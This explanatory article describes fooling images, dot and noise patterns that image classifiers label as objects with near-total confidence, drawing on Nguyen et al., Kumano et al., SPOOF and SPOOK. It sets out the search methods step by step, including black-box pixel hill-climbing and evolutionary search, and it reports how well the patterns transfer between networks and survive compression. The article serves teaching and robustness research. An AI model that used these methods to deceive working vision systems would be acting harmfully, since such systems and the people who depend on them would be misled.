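# Fooling images: how patterns of dots make image classifiers report objects that are not there

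## What an image classifier does and what a fooling image is

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and assigns it one label from a fixed list, such as "lion", "fountain" or "motorcycle". It also outputs its confidence in that label as a number between 0 and 1. A fooling image is a picture that a classifier labels as an object with high confidence, although a person recognises no object in it. Some look like television static, some like repeating wallpaper, and some are black squares with scattered coloured dots.

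The subject goes back to two papers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a barely visible change to a photograph could make a classifier mislabel it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that no photograph was needed. They produced unrecognisable patterns that classifiers labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence, and called them fooling images.

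### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour picture has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A photograph classifier commonly takes colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and calculates its output from them by arithmetic.

The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. It does this once per class, with different weights each time, and the total is the score (or logit) of that class. A lecture from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, works through a picture of only four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The score for "cat" is

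0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

and the weights for the other two classes give 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship". (The slide prints 61.95 for the ship, which leaves out the constant.) "Dog" has the highest score, so "dog" is the label.

Modern networks have many layers between the pixels and the scores. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer computes class scores as in the four-pixel example, but from the output of the earlier layers instead of raw pixels. AlexNet, the University of Toronto network that made this approach famous in 2012, has about 60 million weights.

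AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. A filter is a little grid of weights that yields a large number wherever the pixels under it match a certain pattern, such as a vertical edge. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones to detect combinations of edges, then textures and parts of objects. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so that a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, and every layer then relates all the patches to each other, however far apart they are. Unlike a convolutional network, which has the importance of neighbouring pixels built in, a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from its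 training pictures. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this made it somewhat less accurate than convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures, but that it was as good or better after training on 14 million to 300 million.

Either kind of network ends with a row of scores, which can be any numbers at all, negative ones included. The softmax formula turns them into confidences. If there are *K* classes with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the confidence for class *j* is

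$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

where *e* is about 2.718. Raising *e* to any power gives a positive number, and dividing by the total makes the confidences sum to one. Take three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the confidences come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of 10, 5 and 0 give 99.3% for the top class.

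Multiplying the scores 2, 1 and 0 by five gives 10, 5 and 0. The ranking of the classes and the label stay the same, but the confidence rises from moderate to nearly 100%. In the four-pixel example, "dog" leads "ship" by 377 points, and softmax turns that lead into a confidence within one part in 10¹⁶³ of 100%. Even a toy classifier with four pixels and twelve weights can therefore produce near-total confidence. High confidence reflects a wide gap between scores, which can arise in many ways.

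*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that adding the same amount to every score leaves the confidences unchanged. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 give the same 67%, 24% and 9% as scores of 2, 1 and 0. So if a picture matches every class badly, but one slightly less badly than the rest, the confidences don't show that the match is bad.

The softmax formula also assumes that every picture belongs to exactly one of the classes. Since the confidences must sum to one, a plain classifier cannot output "none of these". The closest output softmax allows is an even spread, with 0.1% confidence in each of 1,000 classes. Nguyen and colleagues mention low confidence in every class as one way their experiments could have turned out. Softmax alone does not explain why this did not happen; the explanation also involves how scores behave far from the training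 data.

### Training, test pictures and gradients

A real classifier gets its weights from training, which starts with random weights and a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. For each picture, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the correct label. A confidence of 69% gives a penalty of 0.37, and one of 10% gives 2.30. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this millions of times. The penalty keeps falling even after the label is right. *Softmax Regression* shows that if a weighted-sum classifier already labels every training picture correctly, scaling up all its weights lowers the penalty further by pushing the confidences towards 0% and 100%, without changing any labels.

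Work on fooling images often uses two collections of pictures, MNIST and ImageNet. MNIST consists of greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, in ten classes. It is easy to classify; LeNet, the network that Nguyen and colleagues tested on it, got 0.94% of the test digits wrong. ImageNet consists of photographs. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the full collection has over 14 million pictures in more than 20,000 categories, but researchers mostly use a part with 1,000 classes and over a million training pictures, which was used for a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. The winner's error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.25% over those years, where an error means that the correct class was not among the network's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports error rates by the same measure of 5.1% for one trained human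 annotator and 12% for another. The copy of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues fooled had an error rate of 42.6% by a stricter measure that counts only the best guess.

These figures measure performance only on photographs that contain one of the 1,000 classes, because the contest had no other kind, so they don't show that the networks are better than people at recognising things in general. Tests of confidence are also limited. A classifier is calibrated if its confidences match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the pictures it labels with 80% confidence have the right label. Engineers check this on labelled pictures held back from training, and a good result does not guarantee that the classifier will be calibrated on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that the training data did not contain. A square of coloured dots is such an input for an ImageNet classifier.

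Someone making a picture to fool a classifier needs to know which changes would raise the score of the desired class. The gradient lists how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score. For the "dog" score in the Stanford example, the gradient is the list of weights, 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, so brightening the third pixel by 10 adds 21 points and changing the fourth has no effect. In a network with many layers, the gradient differs from picture to picture, but a computer can calculate it in one backward pass through the layers. Training uses the same calculation but keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights.

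Computing a gradient this way requires the weights. Someone who has them has white-box access, and someone who can only submit pictures and see the answers has black-box access. In its guide to attacks on AI, NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, defines a white-box attacker more narrowly, as one who also knows the training data and the system's design. It calls everything between white-box and black-box access "gray-box". It considers black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

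### Fooling images and other errors

A classifier can be wrong about an ordinary photograph. *Softmax Regression* gives the example of a blurry product photo that is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The ideal classifier outputs those same probabilities, because the photo itself is ambiguous. Whichever label a classifier or a person chooses for such a photo will sometimes be wrong. Some apparent mistakes are due to the official label rather than the classifier. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found 150 pictures out of 10,000 in which none of the human annotators could find the object named by the official label.

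An adversarial perturbation also starts from a real photograph, but one that the classifier labels correctly. Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that AlexNet labelled correctly and used a computer to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. In one set of examples, AlexNet labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and people could not see the difference. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks other than the one used to make them, an effect known as transfer. More than a decade later, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines such examples by their small distance from a natural input. The definition requires an original picture and an altered copy that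 should receive the same correct label.

A fooling image has no original, and none of the classifier's labels is correct for it. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, started from a black square and added dots until a classifier gave it the label they wanted. Their picture for "fountain" contains nothing that a person would call a fountain. They fooled both convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and the transformer's median confidence in the desired class was 99.6%. Gupta and colleagues regard this as in some respects a worse failure than an adversarial perturbation, because a perturbation makes the classifier misidentify an object that is there, while a nearly empty picture contains no object to misidentify. The comparison seems fair as a description of the classifier, but how much harm either can do depends on who can put such pictures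 in front of a working system.

Fooling images also differ from findings invented in text. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, and it can describe things that are not in a picture, or even a picture that does not exist. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call the latter a mirage. When they asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a skin photograph without attaching one, melanoma was among the common answers. A mirage involves no pixels, whereas the label given to a fooling image depends on its pixels.

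Papers on fooling images often say that a network "sees" or perceives an object in the dots or, in Nguyen and colleagues' wording, believes it to be there. In each case, the experimenters measured a high softmax value for a label such as "lion" or "fountain", so perceiving an object here means outputting its label. This does not imply that anything inside the network resembles the experience of a person who sees a face in a cloud, or that the network could point to the fountain's edge.

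The dots look random but mostly are not, because the computer selects them for their effect on the classifier. In the method of Gupta and colleagues, the computer picks a pixel and a brightness at random, shows the changed picture to the classifier, and keeps the change only if the confidence in the desired class goes up. After 50,000 trials on the vision transformer, about 3.6% of the pixels had changed, or some 1,800 dots.

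Random noise can sometimes fool a classifier without any selection. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 pictures of random noise to a network trained on MNIST, and for 98.35% of them it gave some digit a confidence above 50%. They then replaced softmax, which makes the confidences sum to one, with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, so that the network could answer "none of these". The share fell only to 68%, so the sum-to-one rule can explain only part of the problem. Their noise was also rather extreme, since about half of its pixel values were negative and MNIST pictures contain no negative values. Unselected noise also gives no control over the label, since 45.3% of the network's false digits were fives and none were eights. Getting a particular object out of the 1,000 in ImageNet is harder.

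## How dot patterns are found that a classifier labels as objects

To find a picture that a classifier labels "lion", researchers have a computer start from some picture, change it slightly, check the classifier's confidence in "lion", and build on the changes that raise it. Trying random pictures works poorly because, with 150,528 numbers per picture and 256 possible values for each, there are far more possible pictures than any computer could test. Search methods differ in the starting picture, the kind of change and the access they need to the classifier, and these differences largely determine whether the result looks like static, wallpaper or scattered dots.

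### Evolution with one champion per class

Nguyen and colleagues mostly used evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection. The computer makes randomly altered copies of the pictures it has, keeps the copies that the classifier labels with the most confidence, and then alters those.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" describes a search for pictures for every class a network can report, up to 1,000 in the case of ImageNet. Instead of searching for each class separately, it uses a method called MAP-Elites, which keeps an archive of the picture with the highest confidence so far for each class. In each step, the computer picks a random picture from the archive, alters a copy and runs the network on it to get its confidence in every class. The new picture replaces the stored one in any class where its confidence is higher.

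Suppose, with invented numbers, that the champion for one kind of lizard is a striped pattern with a confidence of 30%. An altered copy gets 35% and replaces it. If the copy also gets 12% for another kind of lizard, whose champion has only 10%, it becomes the champion for that class too. Something similar happened in the actual runs, where one type of picture ended up with high confidence for three kinds of lizard and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. The search needs only black-box access, because it uses only the confidences that the network returns.

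The simplest version alters pixels independently. It starts from random static, and each number in a picture initially has a 10% chance of changing when the computer copies the picture. That chance halves every 1,000 generations, where a generation is one round of copying and selection. Within 50 generations, for every digit, the runs were producing pictures that LeNet, the network for handwritten digits, identified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. After 200 generations the median confidence was 99.99%, though the pictures still looked like static.

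Nguyen and colleagues then tried another way of encoding pictures, which they thought might produce recognisable images. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Running it once for each pixel draws the whole picture. If the brightness depends on the sine of the horizontal position, the picture has vertical stripes. If it depends on a bell curve centred on the middle, the left and right halves mirror each other. The evolutionary algorithm changes the CPPN instead of the pixels, so a small change can affect the whole picture.

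Visitors to the website PicBreeder had already bred pictures of objects from CPPNs by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's labels for those pictures often matched the names the visitors had given them. Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped their own method would also produce recognisable objects. On MNIST it instead produced strokes and bars that nobody would read as the digits in question, again with a median confidence of 99.99% after 200 generations.

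### Static and regular patterns on ImageNet

AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Its pictures were 256 pixels wide and high, with three numbers per pixel, so evolution had 196,608 numbers to adjust instead of the 784 in an MNIST picture. Nguyen and colleagues also averaged the confidence over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture, so a pattern that worked only in one exact position would have scored badly. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although evolution reached 99% or more for 45 of them.

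The regular patterns from CPPNs did much better with a quarter of the generations. Their median confidence was 88.11%, and many reached 99.99%. AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real test photographs was 60.3%, or 86.7% on the ones it labelled correctly. This comparison favours the patterns, because only they were evolved for high confidence. Still, a confidence threshold high enough to reject most of the patterns would also reject many correctly labelled photographs.

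The patterns were least successful at fooling AlexNet in about 130 classes of dogs and cats. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. AlexNet had trained on more pictures of dogs and cats than of most other things, which may have made it harder to fool in these classes. Alternatively, a pattern that raises the score for one breed of spaniel may also raise the scores for other spaniels, and softmax then divides the confidence among them.

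The poor result for static depended on the length of the search. Gupta and colleagues repeated the 2014 experiments on AlexNet and two later networks: ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network from 2015, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020. With the original settings, the median confidence on AlexNet was close to the original results, at 25.89% for static and 90.81% for regular patterns. Gupta and colleagues then gave both methods a larger population of pictures and 50,000 trials per class, where a trial is one picture submitted to the classifier. The table shows the median confidence over the 1,000 classes.

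| Classifier | Static, 8,000 trials | Static, 50,000 trials | Regular patterns, 2,000 trials | Regular patterns, 50,000 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 90.81% | 99.15% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 51.62% | 81.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 79.48% | 92.41% |

On AlexNet, static went from far behind the regular patterns to slightly ahead of them. The low figure from 2014 therefore reflects a search that stopped early, and is little evidence of how well AlexNet resists static. In such experiments, a failed search does not prove that no fooling image exists, because the method may have been too weak. On the vision transformer, the newest of the three networks, static reached a median of 95% within the original 8,000 trials.

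### Following the gradient

Evolution works by trial and error, and each trial tests one random alteration. With white-box access, a computer can instead calculate the gradient and change every pixel in a useful direction at once. Nguyen and colleagues used this as their third method, known as gradient ascent. If *x* is the picture and *p* the confidence in the desired class, each step is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta \, \nabla p(x)$$

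where ∇*p* is the gradient of the confidence and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. They started from the average of the ImageNet pictures, added a trace of random noise, and repeated the step until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The results were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from both kinds of evolved picture.

Other researchers had used nearly the same procedure to draw what a network had learned about a class, and their pictures did show dog faces and fox ears. They had added a penalty that kept pixel values from growing too large. When Nguyen and colleagues moved every picture 1% of the way back towards the ImageNet average after each step, the pictures became more recognisable and the average confidence fell slightly, to 98.6%. With a smaller step size and some blurring, certain pictures became clearer still, but many classes never reached 99% confidence.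 The recognisable parts thus came from added rules about what a picture should look like, and searching for high confidence alone does very little to produce them.

### A few dots on small photographs

Many of the evolved patterns share a feature with the object named by their label, such as red stitching for "baseball", and a network could be responding to that feature. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, asked whether a picture without such features could also fool a network. They changed only a few pixels in a single-colour picture and called the results sparse fooling images.

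Their main search method, differential evolution, represents a picture as a short list of dots, each with a position and a colour. The computer keeps 500 such lists. To make a new one, it picks three lists at random and adds half the difference between two of them to the third. The new list replaces an old one if the classifier assigns it a higher confidence in the desired class. The search uses only the classifier's output, so it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals (black-box access). The length of each list is fixed in advance, so the number of dots cannot grow.

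Kumano and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide and high, in ten classes such as "plane", "cat" and "truck". VGG16, a convolutional network, had 0% confidence that a black picture showed a plane, but 99% after five pixels were changed. Five dots on black gave an average of 99% for each of the ten classes, and a single dot gave 99% for "bird". ResNet-50 was harder to fool. Five dots on black gave 99% for "plane" but 0% for "car", which took 125 dots. ResNet-50 also labelled a plain green square with no dots "plane" with 99% confidence.

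Other background colours were more difficult. On blue, differential evolution never got VGG16 above 0% for "car", even with 125 dots. Kumano and colleagues then used a white-box method that starts from a real photograph of a car and looks for a mostly blue picture that produces similar numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. This produced blue pictures that VGG16 labelled "car", but without a fixed limit on the number of dots. The researchers suspect that the search, rather than the network, caused the earlier failures.

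For the simplest classifiers, they also proved exactly when a few dots are enough. Take a weighted-sum classifier with two classes, A and B, and let *d*ᵢ be the weight of pixel *i* for A minus its weight for B. With two classes, softmax gives A a confidence of at least *M* if A's score leads B's by at least ln(*M*/(1 − *M*)). On a black background every pixel is zero and adds nothing to either score. A dot with the maximum brightness *R* at pixel *i* adds *R* × *d*ᵢ to A's lead. The best places for *k* dots are therefore the pixels with the *k* largest positive differences, and the dots succeed if

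$$R \, (d_{(1)} + d_{(2)} + \dots + d_{(k)}) \geq \ln \frac{M}{1-M}$$

where *d*₍₁₎ is the largest difference, *d*₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. (The formula leaves out the constants that a real classifier adds to its scores.) A confidence of 90% takes a lead of 2.2, one of 99% takes 4.6, and one of 99.99% takes 9.2. If the maximum brightness is 255, the differences have to add up to only 0.036 for 99.99% confidence. Each extra dot adds to the lead, and going from 90% to 99.99% takes a lead only a little over four times as large.

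Kumano and colleagues proved similar but weaker results for two more complex types of classifier, and concluded that complex models are more likely to be vulnerable. Their comparison of the models assumes that all the relevant weights are positive. Trained networks have both positive and negative weights, so the mathematics makes the conclusion plausible for them but does not prove it.

They also suspected max pooling, a component of many convolutional networks. It divides a layer's output into small blocks and passes on only the largest number from each, which discards exact positions. On MNIST, five dots on black, grey or white almost always brought the confidence of a network with max pooling to about 100% for any digit. Without max pooling, the same network mostly stayed at 0% on grey and white, but it still reached 100% for every digit on black, the background of real MNIST digits. The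 explanation also does not extend to vision transformers, because ViT-B/16 has no max pooling and was easier to fool with static than either convolutional network. CapsNet, a different design, never went above 21% on the dot pictures, but this is weak evidence of resistance because its average confidence on real digits was only 20%.

The method mostly failed on ImageNet. Five dots cover only 0.01% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture. ResNet-50 classified nearly all the five-dot pictures with low confidence, and the dog and cat classes were again among those where the method worked worst. However, Kumano and colleagues found one grey picture with ten dots that ResNet-50 labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence. The search used 1,000 candidates over 30,000 rounds, or about 30 million trials.

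### SPOOF, one dot at a time

In SPOOF, Gupta and colleagues dropped the fixed number of dots and simplified the search. The search works on a single picture per class, which starts completely black, and uses no population or gradient. Each trial sets one of the three colour values of a random pixel to a random number between 0 and 1, and the change stays only if it raises confidence in the desired class.

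In this example with invented numbers, the desired class is "maze", and the classifier has 0.050% confidence in it for the black picture. The computer sets the red value of a pixel near the top to 0.62. The confidence drops to 0.048%, so the computer turns the pixel black again. Next it sets the green value of a pixel near the middle to 0.90, and the confidence rises to 0.053%. The picture now has one green dot, and later changes have to beat 0.053%. A faint blue dot near the bottom gives 0.052%, which is better than the black picture but worse than the current one, so the computer removes it. Then the computer happens to pick the red value of the green dot. Raising it turns the dot yellow and increases the confidence to 0.058%, so the computer keeps the change.

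The computer does this 50,000 times for each class. A picture has 150,528 colour values and the computer picks among them at random, so it never tries about 70% of them. It also never accepts a change that lowers the classifier's confidence, so it could in principle get stuck at a low level. This seldom happens, which suggests that many changes raise the confidence. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to how smoothly the networks respond to small changes.

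They ran the search for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five different sequences of random numbers. Their main table reports medians over the classes, and the supplement gives the means.

| Classifier | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Pixels changed (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet (2012) | 96.85% | 75.42% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 98.02% | 79.53% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 (2020) | 99.61% | 99.41% | 3.62% |

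Judged by their medians, the three networks are almost equally easy to fool, but their means differ. On AlexNet, half of the classes reached at least 96.85%, so the other half must have averaged only about 52% to bring the overall mean down to 75.42%. The lower half on ResNet-50 averaged about 60%. The search therefore worked extremely well for most classes on both networks but poorly for a substantial minority. On ViT-B/16, it worked for practically all classes, including dogs and cats. All three networks have the same 1,000 classes, so this result counts against the idea that having many similar classes is enough to protect a classifier.

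The choice of average also affects the comparison with the older methods. With the same 50,000 trials on AlexNet, mean confidence was 93.76% for evolved static, 91.43% for regular patterns and 75.42% for SPOOF, although Gupta and colleagues describe SPOOF's confidence as generally comparable or higher. SPOOF had the highest mean on ResNet-50 and was level with static on the vision transformer. Its advantages in speed and sparsity are clearer. On one type of data-centre chip, SPOOF took 12 minutes to run all 1,000 classes on AlexNet, compared with almost two hours for static and about three days for regular patterns. It also leaves more than 96% of the picture black, while the older methods fill the whole picture.

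ResNet-50 took the fewest dots to fool, about 600 per picture. That is still about 60 times as many as in the centipede picture that Kumano and colleagues found for a network of the same design. The difference in the number of dots probably explains most of the difference between the two methods' results on ImageNet. Kumano and colleagues' method had to find a few dots that worked together, whereas SPOOF can add hundreds that each help a little.

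Starting from a white background instead of a black one also led to high confidence, though somewhat more slowly. Starting from random static worked least well. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool in that case, but ViT-B/16 remained easy to fool. SPOOF also worked on LeNet, where it reached 99.68% confidence after changing 21% of the pixels, or about 165 of the 784. It used about an eighth as many trials as the older methods. When Gupta and colleagues retrained the last layer of the ImageNet networks with fooling images as an extra class, SPOOF still succeeded but needed more trials.

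SPOOF requires the classifier's exact confidence in the desired class, which an attacker may not have. At the start of a search, that confidence can be a tiny fraction of a percent, and the changes to it are tiny too. If a service returns only its best label or rounds confidences to whole percentages, this simple version cannot distinguish helpful dots from useless ones.

### The same search on newer networks

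SPOOF's three classifiers date from 2012 to 2020. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) applied almost the same search to OpenCLIP and DINOv3, two newer families of network that many image systems now use as components. Both are encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding and have no fixed list of classes and no softmax confidences. OpenCLIP learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. DINOv3, from 2025, learned from pictures alone.

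Programs compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. To use an encoder as a classifier, one encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a fountain" for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and takes the phrase most similar to the picture as the label. DINOv3 cannot encode text, so the experimenters represented each class by the average embedding of 50 photographs. The search started from a white picture and kept each dot that raised the similarity to the desired class. It succeeded if that class ranked first among the 1,000.

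The search brought 94.1% of classes to first place on OpenCLIP and 85.8% on DINOv3, after changing only 0.29% and 0.61% of the colour values. On OpenCLIP, the dots had a higher average similarity to the phrase for the object than real photographs of it did, at 0.33 against 0.27. The blank white picture scored 0.18. First place only means that the other 999 classes matched less well, so these percentages are not comparable with the confidences in the SPOOF table. But the search does also work on newer networks and on those that do not end in softmax.

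Gupta and colleagues showed the role of selection with a control. For each successful picture, they made another with the same number of changes in random places and with random values. The desired class came first for 0.1% of these pictures, the rate expected from guessing. The starting picture mattered more than in SPOOF. On OpenCLIP, the success rate was 94.1% from white, 35.3% from black and no better than guessing from random static. Larger versions of DINOv3 were somewhat harder to fool, with success rates of 96.5%, 85.8% and 72.5% from the smallest to the largest. All three had the same 50,000 trials. Because a longer search helped with static on AlexNet, the largest version's advantage may not last with more trials.

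The researchers also gradually blended the dot pictures into real photographs of the same class. The similarity usually dropped sharply partway and recovered only near the real photograph. It should have stayed high throughout if the dots were a faint version of what the photograph contains. Blending also fades the dots, which could explain part of the drop.

### Whether a pattern fools other networks

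Every method so far tailors a picture to one network. If the picture also fools other networks, an attacker can make it using their own network, without access to the one they want to fool. This transfer also gives a hint about what the picture contains, because two networks that respond to it in the same way have probably learned something in common.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether regular patterns evolved to fool one network also fool another. They trained two copies of the same ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved 1,000 patterns on each, and submitted them to the other copy. On average, both copies gave the same label to 64.4% of the patterns, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. Both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1%. For two copies of the MNIST network, the corresponding figures were 46.0% and 27.3%.

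Patterns transferred less often between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the patterns evolved on GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network, and 17.3% transferred in the opposite direction. Both rates are still around 200 times what guessing would produce, so some of the weaknesses the patterns exploit are common to networks trained on the same photographs, while others are specific to one design or even one trained copy.

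Pictures that fool several networks need not be rare even if few transfer from one network to another, because a search on one network doesn't select for transfer. Nguyen and colleagues also evolved patterns against three networks together, scoring each pattern by the networks' average confidence. After 4,000 generations, this average had a median of 65.2% and was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

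Dots transfer between networks less well than regular patterns on large pictures. On CIFAR-10, Kumano and colleagues counted the five-dot pictures that scored at least 90% on one network and then on another. Of those made for ResNet-50, which was harder to fool, 45% also fooled VGG16, but only 9% of those made for VGG16 fooled ResNet-50. In the SPOOK experiments, with 1,000 classes, dots almost never transferred. Dots made for OpenCLIP got DINOv3 to rank the desired class first in 0.6% of cases, and dots made for DINOv3 did the same on OpenCLIP in 0.2%. Even between two versions of OpenCLIP that cut the picture into patches of different sizes, the rate was about 1% or less.

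A related experiment that started from real photographs supports the same conclusion. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) used gradients to move a photograph as far as possible from the original while keeping the network's correct label. The objects turned into coloured noise, but the network's confidence stayed near 100%. A second network gave the same label to about 97% of such pictures made from MNIST, 36% from CIFAR-10 and 10% from ImageNet. When Borji altered the ImageNet pictures even more, the second network kept the label for none of them. The less altered ImageNet pictures may still have contained traces of the photographs, so even 10% could be too high an estimate of how often the noise alone transfers to another network.

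Someone who wants to fool a particular system with dots therefore has to run the search on that system or on an exact copy of its network. The picture also has to reach the system unaltered. When Gupta and colleagues saved a sample of their OpenCLIP pictures as JPEG files at quality 75, the success rate fell from 93.8% to 14.1%. Cropping them to the central 90% reduced it to 4.7%, and on DINOv3 the JPEG files never succeeded. The search that produced these dots did not include compression or cropping. Nguyen and colleagues evolved their static to work across ten cropped and mirrored versions, and it still reached 99% for 45 classes on AlexNet, so a search that includes such changes can find patterns that withstand them.

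## Why a classifier can be certain about an image unlike its training data

A photograph classifier computes its scores from 150,528 numbers. Even if each number contributes very little, the contributions can add up to a large score if most have the same sign. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that this arithmetic explains both adversarial perturbations and fooling images. Their linear account explains why selected dots fool the classifier much more effectively than random ones, although later experiments contradict part of it.

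### Small contributions that add up

Take a weighted-sum classifier, and let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Suppose the weights for "lion" have an average size of 0.001 and are positive about as often as negative. Someone who knows the weights changes every value in a picture by 0.1, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds 0.0001 to the score on average, and together they add

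150,528 × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 15.

If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the contributions cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.04. The total effect of well-chosen changes grows in proportion to *n*, the number of values in the picture, while that of random changes typically grows only in proportion to √*n*, which is 388 for a picture of this size.

Softmax turns this difference in scores into a large difference in confidence. If all 1,000 classes start with equal scores, each has a confidence of 0.1%. Raising the score for "lion" by 15 points increases its confidence to 99.97%, while raising it by 0.04 points increases its confidence to 0.104%.

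The values in a black picture can't be lowered, but raising one from 0 to 1 adds its whole weight to the score. If the weights follow a bell curve, the 5,000 largest average nearly 0.003, so setting those values, 3.3% of the picture's total, to full brightness also adds about 15 points. Doing the same to 5,000 random values would typically change the score by about 0.07. A few selected dots can therefore have the same effect as a slight change to the whole picture, while randomly chosen dots almost never do. The SPOOF search of Gupta and colleagues selects such dots without access to the weights.

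A weighted sum measures only how well a picture lines up with the weights. A faint pattern that lines up with them can therefore outweigh a much stronger one that does not, even if a person notices only the stronger one. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this effect to steganography, the practice of hiding messages in pictures.

### From weighted sums to networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a network with many layers, though not itself a weighted sum, behaves much like one because engineers design it that way. The most common non-linear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Goodfellow's team mostly used maxout networks in their experiments, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Both designs are made of straight pieces, which makes the networks easier to train.

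To test the idea, they calculated the gradient once for each picture and changed every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever made the correct label less likely. On MNIST, with changes of 0.25, a plain weighted-sum classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. If the scores curved sharply, one gradient would poorly predict the effect of changes this large. Training on digits with random changes of the same size helped little, as a maxout network trained this way still mislabelled 86.2% of the digits altered along the gradient.

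"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots a classifier's ten scores as a single digit image is changed along its gradient direction. The scores form nearly straight segments, and wrong labels persist over long stretches. The predictions become more extreme further out, where the picture no longer resembles a digit. On this account, adversarial perturbations and fooling images can lie along the same line, at different distances from a real picture.

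### Confidence on random noise

A maxout network reported a digit for 98.35% of the noise pictures mentioned earlier, with an average confidence of 92.8%, even though the calculation above suggests that random changes do very little. A weighted-sum classifier gave some digit more than 50% confidence for 59.8% of the same pictures, with an average confidence of 70.8%, so the problem does not require many layers.

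These results fit the linear account better than they seem to. The noise came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so its values were typically several times larger than the changes of 0.1 in the example, and many fell outside the valid range. A classifier for pictures of 784 pixels also needs larger weights than one with 150,528 inputs to produce equally large scores. Both differences make the random contributions to a score add up to a larger total, even though they partly cancel. Any digit also counted as an error, and when ten scores are scattered at random, one usually has a lead over the rest.

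Goodfellow and colleagues also gave 1,000 pictures of noise to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and it reported an object with more than 50% confidence for 93.4% of them. The labels were as lopsided as on MNIST. About half of these false objects were frogs, and none were planes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. The researchers then altered the noise with a single step along the gradient for a desired class. This worked every time for "truck" and 24.7% of the time for "plane", the hardest class. The average across the ten classes was 75.3%, so a few attempts were generally enough.

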